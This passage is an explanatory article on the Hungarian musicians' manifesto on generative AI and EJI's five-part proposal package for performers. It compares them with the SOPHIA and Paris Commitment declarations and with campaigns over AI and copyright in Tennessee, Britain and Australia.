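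Two days after the manifesto's publication, the headline of F. Tóth's article raised the possibility of it coming before parliament. No public record shows that Artisjus and EJI have sent the manifesto to decision-makers, as they promised, or that a minister, parliamentary committee or party has taken it up.

The signatures do not oblige parliament to debate the text. A minister, a member of parliament or somebody else entitled to propose laws would have to introduce a bill, and the manifesto is too general to serve as one. Two months is a short time for a new government with 83 other bills, so its silence does not mean it has rejected the manifesto.

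EJI made a second attempt on 10 November, at its 40th anniversary event. Its director, Pál Tomori, announced a package of proposals for improving performers' careers, and said that EJI had sent it to the state secretariat for culture in Tarr's ministry. Index's *Változásokat követelnek az előadóművészek jogaiért, ötpilléres életpályamodellt javasolnak* (2026) reports that the package is meant for actors, dancers and circus artists as well as musicians. Ancsy lists its five parts:

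1. a review of the law on support for performing arts organisations and on employment in them
2. a renewal of the system of competitive cultural grants
3. taxes and contributions better suited to artistic work
4. modern rules on audiovisual rights in the Copyright Act
5. measures to reduce the harm caused by generative AI

AI comes last, and the published description gives no details of the measures. Tomori called for strict regulation of generative AI that replaces human performance, a broader and less precise demand than any of the manifesto's four. He also asked for royalties to follow inflation again. Tax rules and grants probably affect most EJI members' income this year more than Suno does.

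The package's advantage over the manifesto is that it went to a named office that can answer it. The culture secretariat can act on grants alone, and the government was already reforming the National Cultural Fund before EJI's announcement. The last two parts would need help from elsewhere in government. No reply to the package was publicly known by early December either.

### A campaign without public opponents

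The Hungarian press mostly reported the manifesto without disputing it. PCWPlus openly supported it and hoped that organisations from other arts would join. The site argued that copyright law was outdated for the internet even before AI, and was too weak to hold a multibillion-dollar company to account. GEMA's victories over OpenAI and Suno in Munich are not final, but they are good evidence that existing law can hold such companies to account.

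No detailed criticism of the manifesto from a Hungarian lawyer, technology company or musician who works with AI had become prominent by early December. This is only weak evidence that they agree with it, because the best-known music generators are foreign and few Hungarian companies would lose directly from a permission rule. The manifesto also doesn't include a price, so nobody has to work out what its demands would cost. Hotels and radio stations would have more reason to object if Artisjus proposed a charge for generated music.

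The manifesto treats human artists and AI users as separate groups, but some musicians are both, and they have the most to discuss with the signatories. Bernadett Gángó, a lyricist, made her original version of "Movin' To The Sun" with AI. If AI companies had to license every song they train their generators on, her subscription might cost more, but a fair system of income could also pay her when other people's generators were trained on her lyrics.

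### Two other declarations

The Hungarian National Commission for UNESCO published its *SOPHIA AI Ethics Manifesto* in November 2025, almost a year before the musicians' text. Its central image comes from the composer Béla Bartók, who urged people to seek a "pure, fresh and healthy source". The commission asks institutions, communities and developers to design AI as a companion instead of an "extractive machine". It also calls for "analogue-first" practices, communities' control over their own stories and digital culture, and a fair share for those who help create.

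SOPHIA sets out ethical principles rather than proposals for a law. Its published summary contains no rule on permission, payment or labels, so a developer could endorse it by email and go on training a music generator as before. It also covers much more than music, including peace and "planetary consciousness". Its "fair share" resembles the manifesto's third demand, but only the musicians identify who should receive the money.

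The Paris Commitment, which CISAC adopted at its centenary assembly in June 2026, is closer to the manifesto. *The Paris Commitment* (2026) states that "human creativity must be protected, respected, and sustained" in an age of rapid advances in AI. According to GEMA, creators signed it on stage before more than 450 people, and the signatories include Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, who is CISAC's president, and the composer Jean-Michel Jarre.

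It sets out four principles: protecting human creativity and cultural diversity; transparency, licensing and fair payment in AI systems; support for collective management; and a duty on governments to safeguard creators' rights. CISAC addresses them to governments, technology companies and cultural industries worldwide, so its terms have to fit very different legal systems.

The Hungarian manifesto is the most specific of the three. It names music generators, sets out what they should not do without permission, and covers imitation, which the published principles of the other two omit. Two collecting societies wrote the manifesto, but unlike the Paris Commitment, it does not mention such societies in its demands. It also leaves the hardest choices to legislators.

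### Do such campaigns lead to laws?

Neither the Paris Commitment nor SOPHIA is known to have led to a law, and SOPHIA did not ask for one. Campaigns elsewhere have had mixed results.

Musicians have had the most success in winning legal protection for their voices. Tennessee passed a law on voices in 2024 after lobbying by the music industry. The state's politicians had an unusually strong reason to listen because Tennessee is the home of American country music. The federal NO FAKES Act has also had well-known supporters, but when Complete Music Update reported on it, senators had only introduced it.

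British musicians campaigned unsuccessfully for a law closer to the manifesto's first demand. In May 2025 more than 400 artists, including Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa, backed an amendment that would have made AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they used. The House of Lords voted for it repeatedly, but the government's majority in the Commons rejected it. The Data (Use and Access) Act passed that June without the amendment, and only requires the government to publish reports on the subject.

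In Australia, creators succeeded in keeping the law as it was. The government ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025, after a public body raised the idea and artists protested. The campaign has continued, and the *Open letter* from ARIA, the country's recording industry association, has more than 4,000 signatures. When musicians and writers went to parliament in July 2026, ARIA's chief executive asked the government to "hold the line", according to ArtistDirect's *Australian Creatives Rally at Parliament House to Push AI Licensing Reforms* (2026).

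Hungarian musicians are in a harder position on AI training than Australian musicians, because Hungary's parliament cannot by itself remove the exception they oppose. They are better placed than American musicians to get protection for their voices, since a short amendment to the Civil Code would not need EU agreement.
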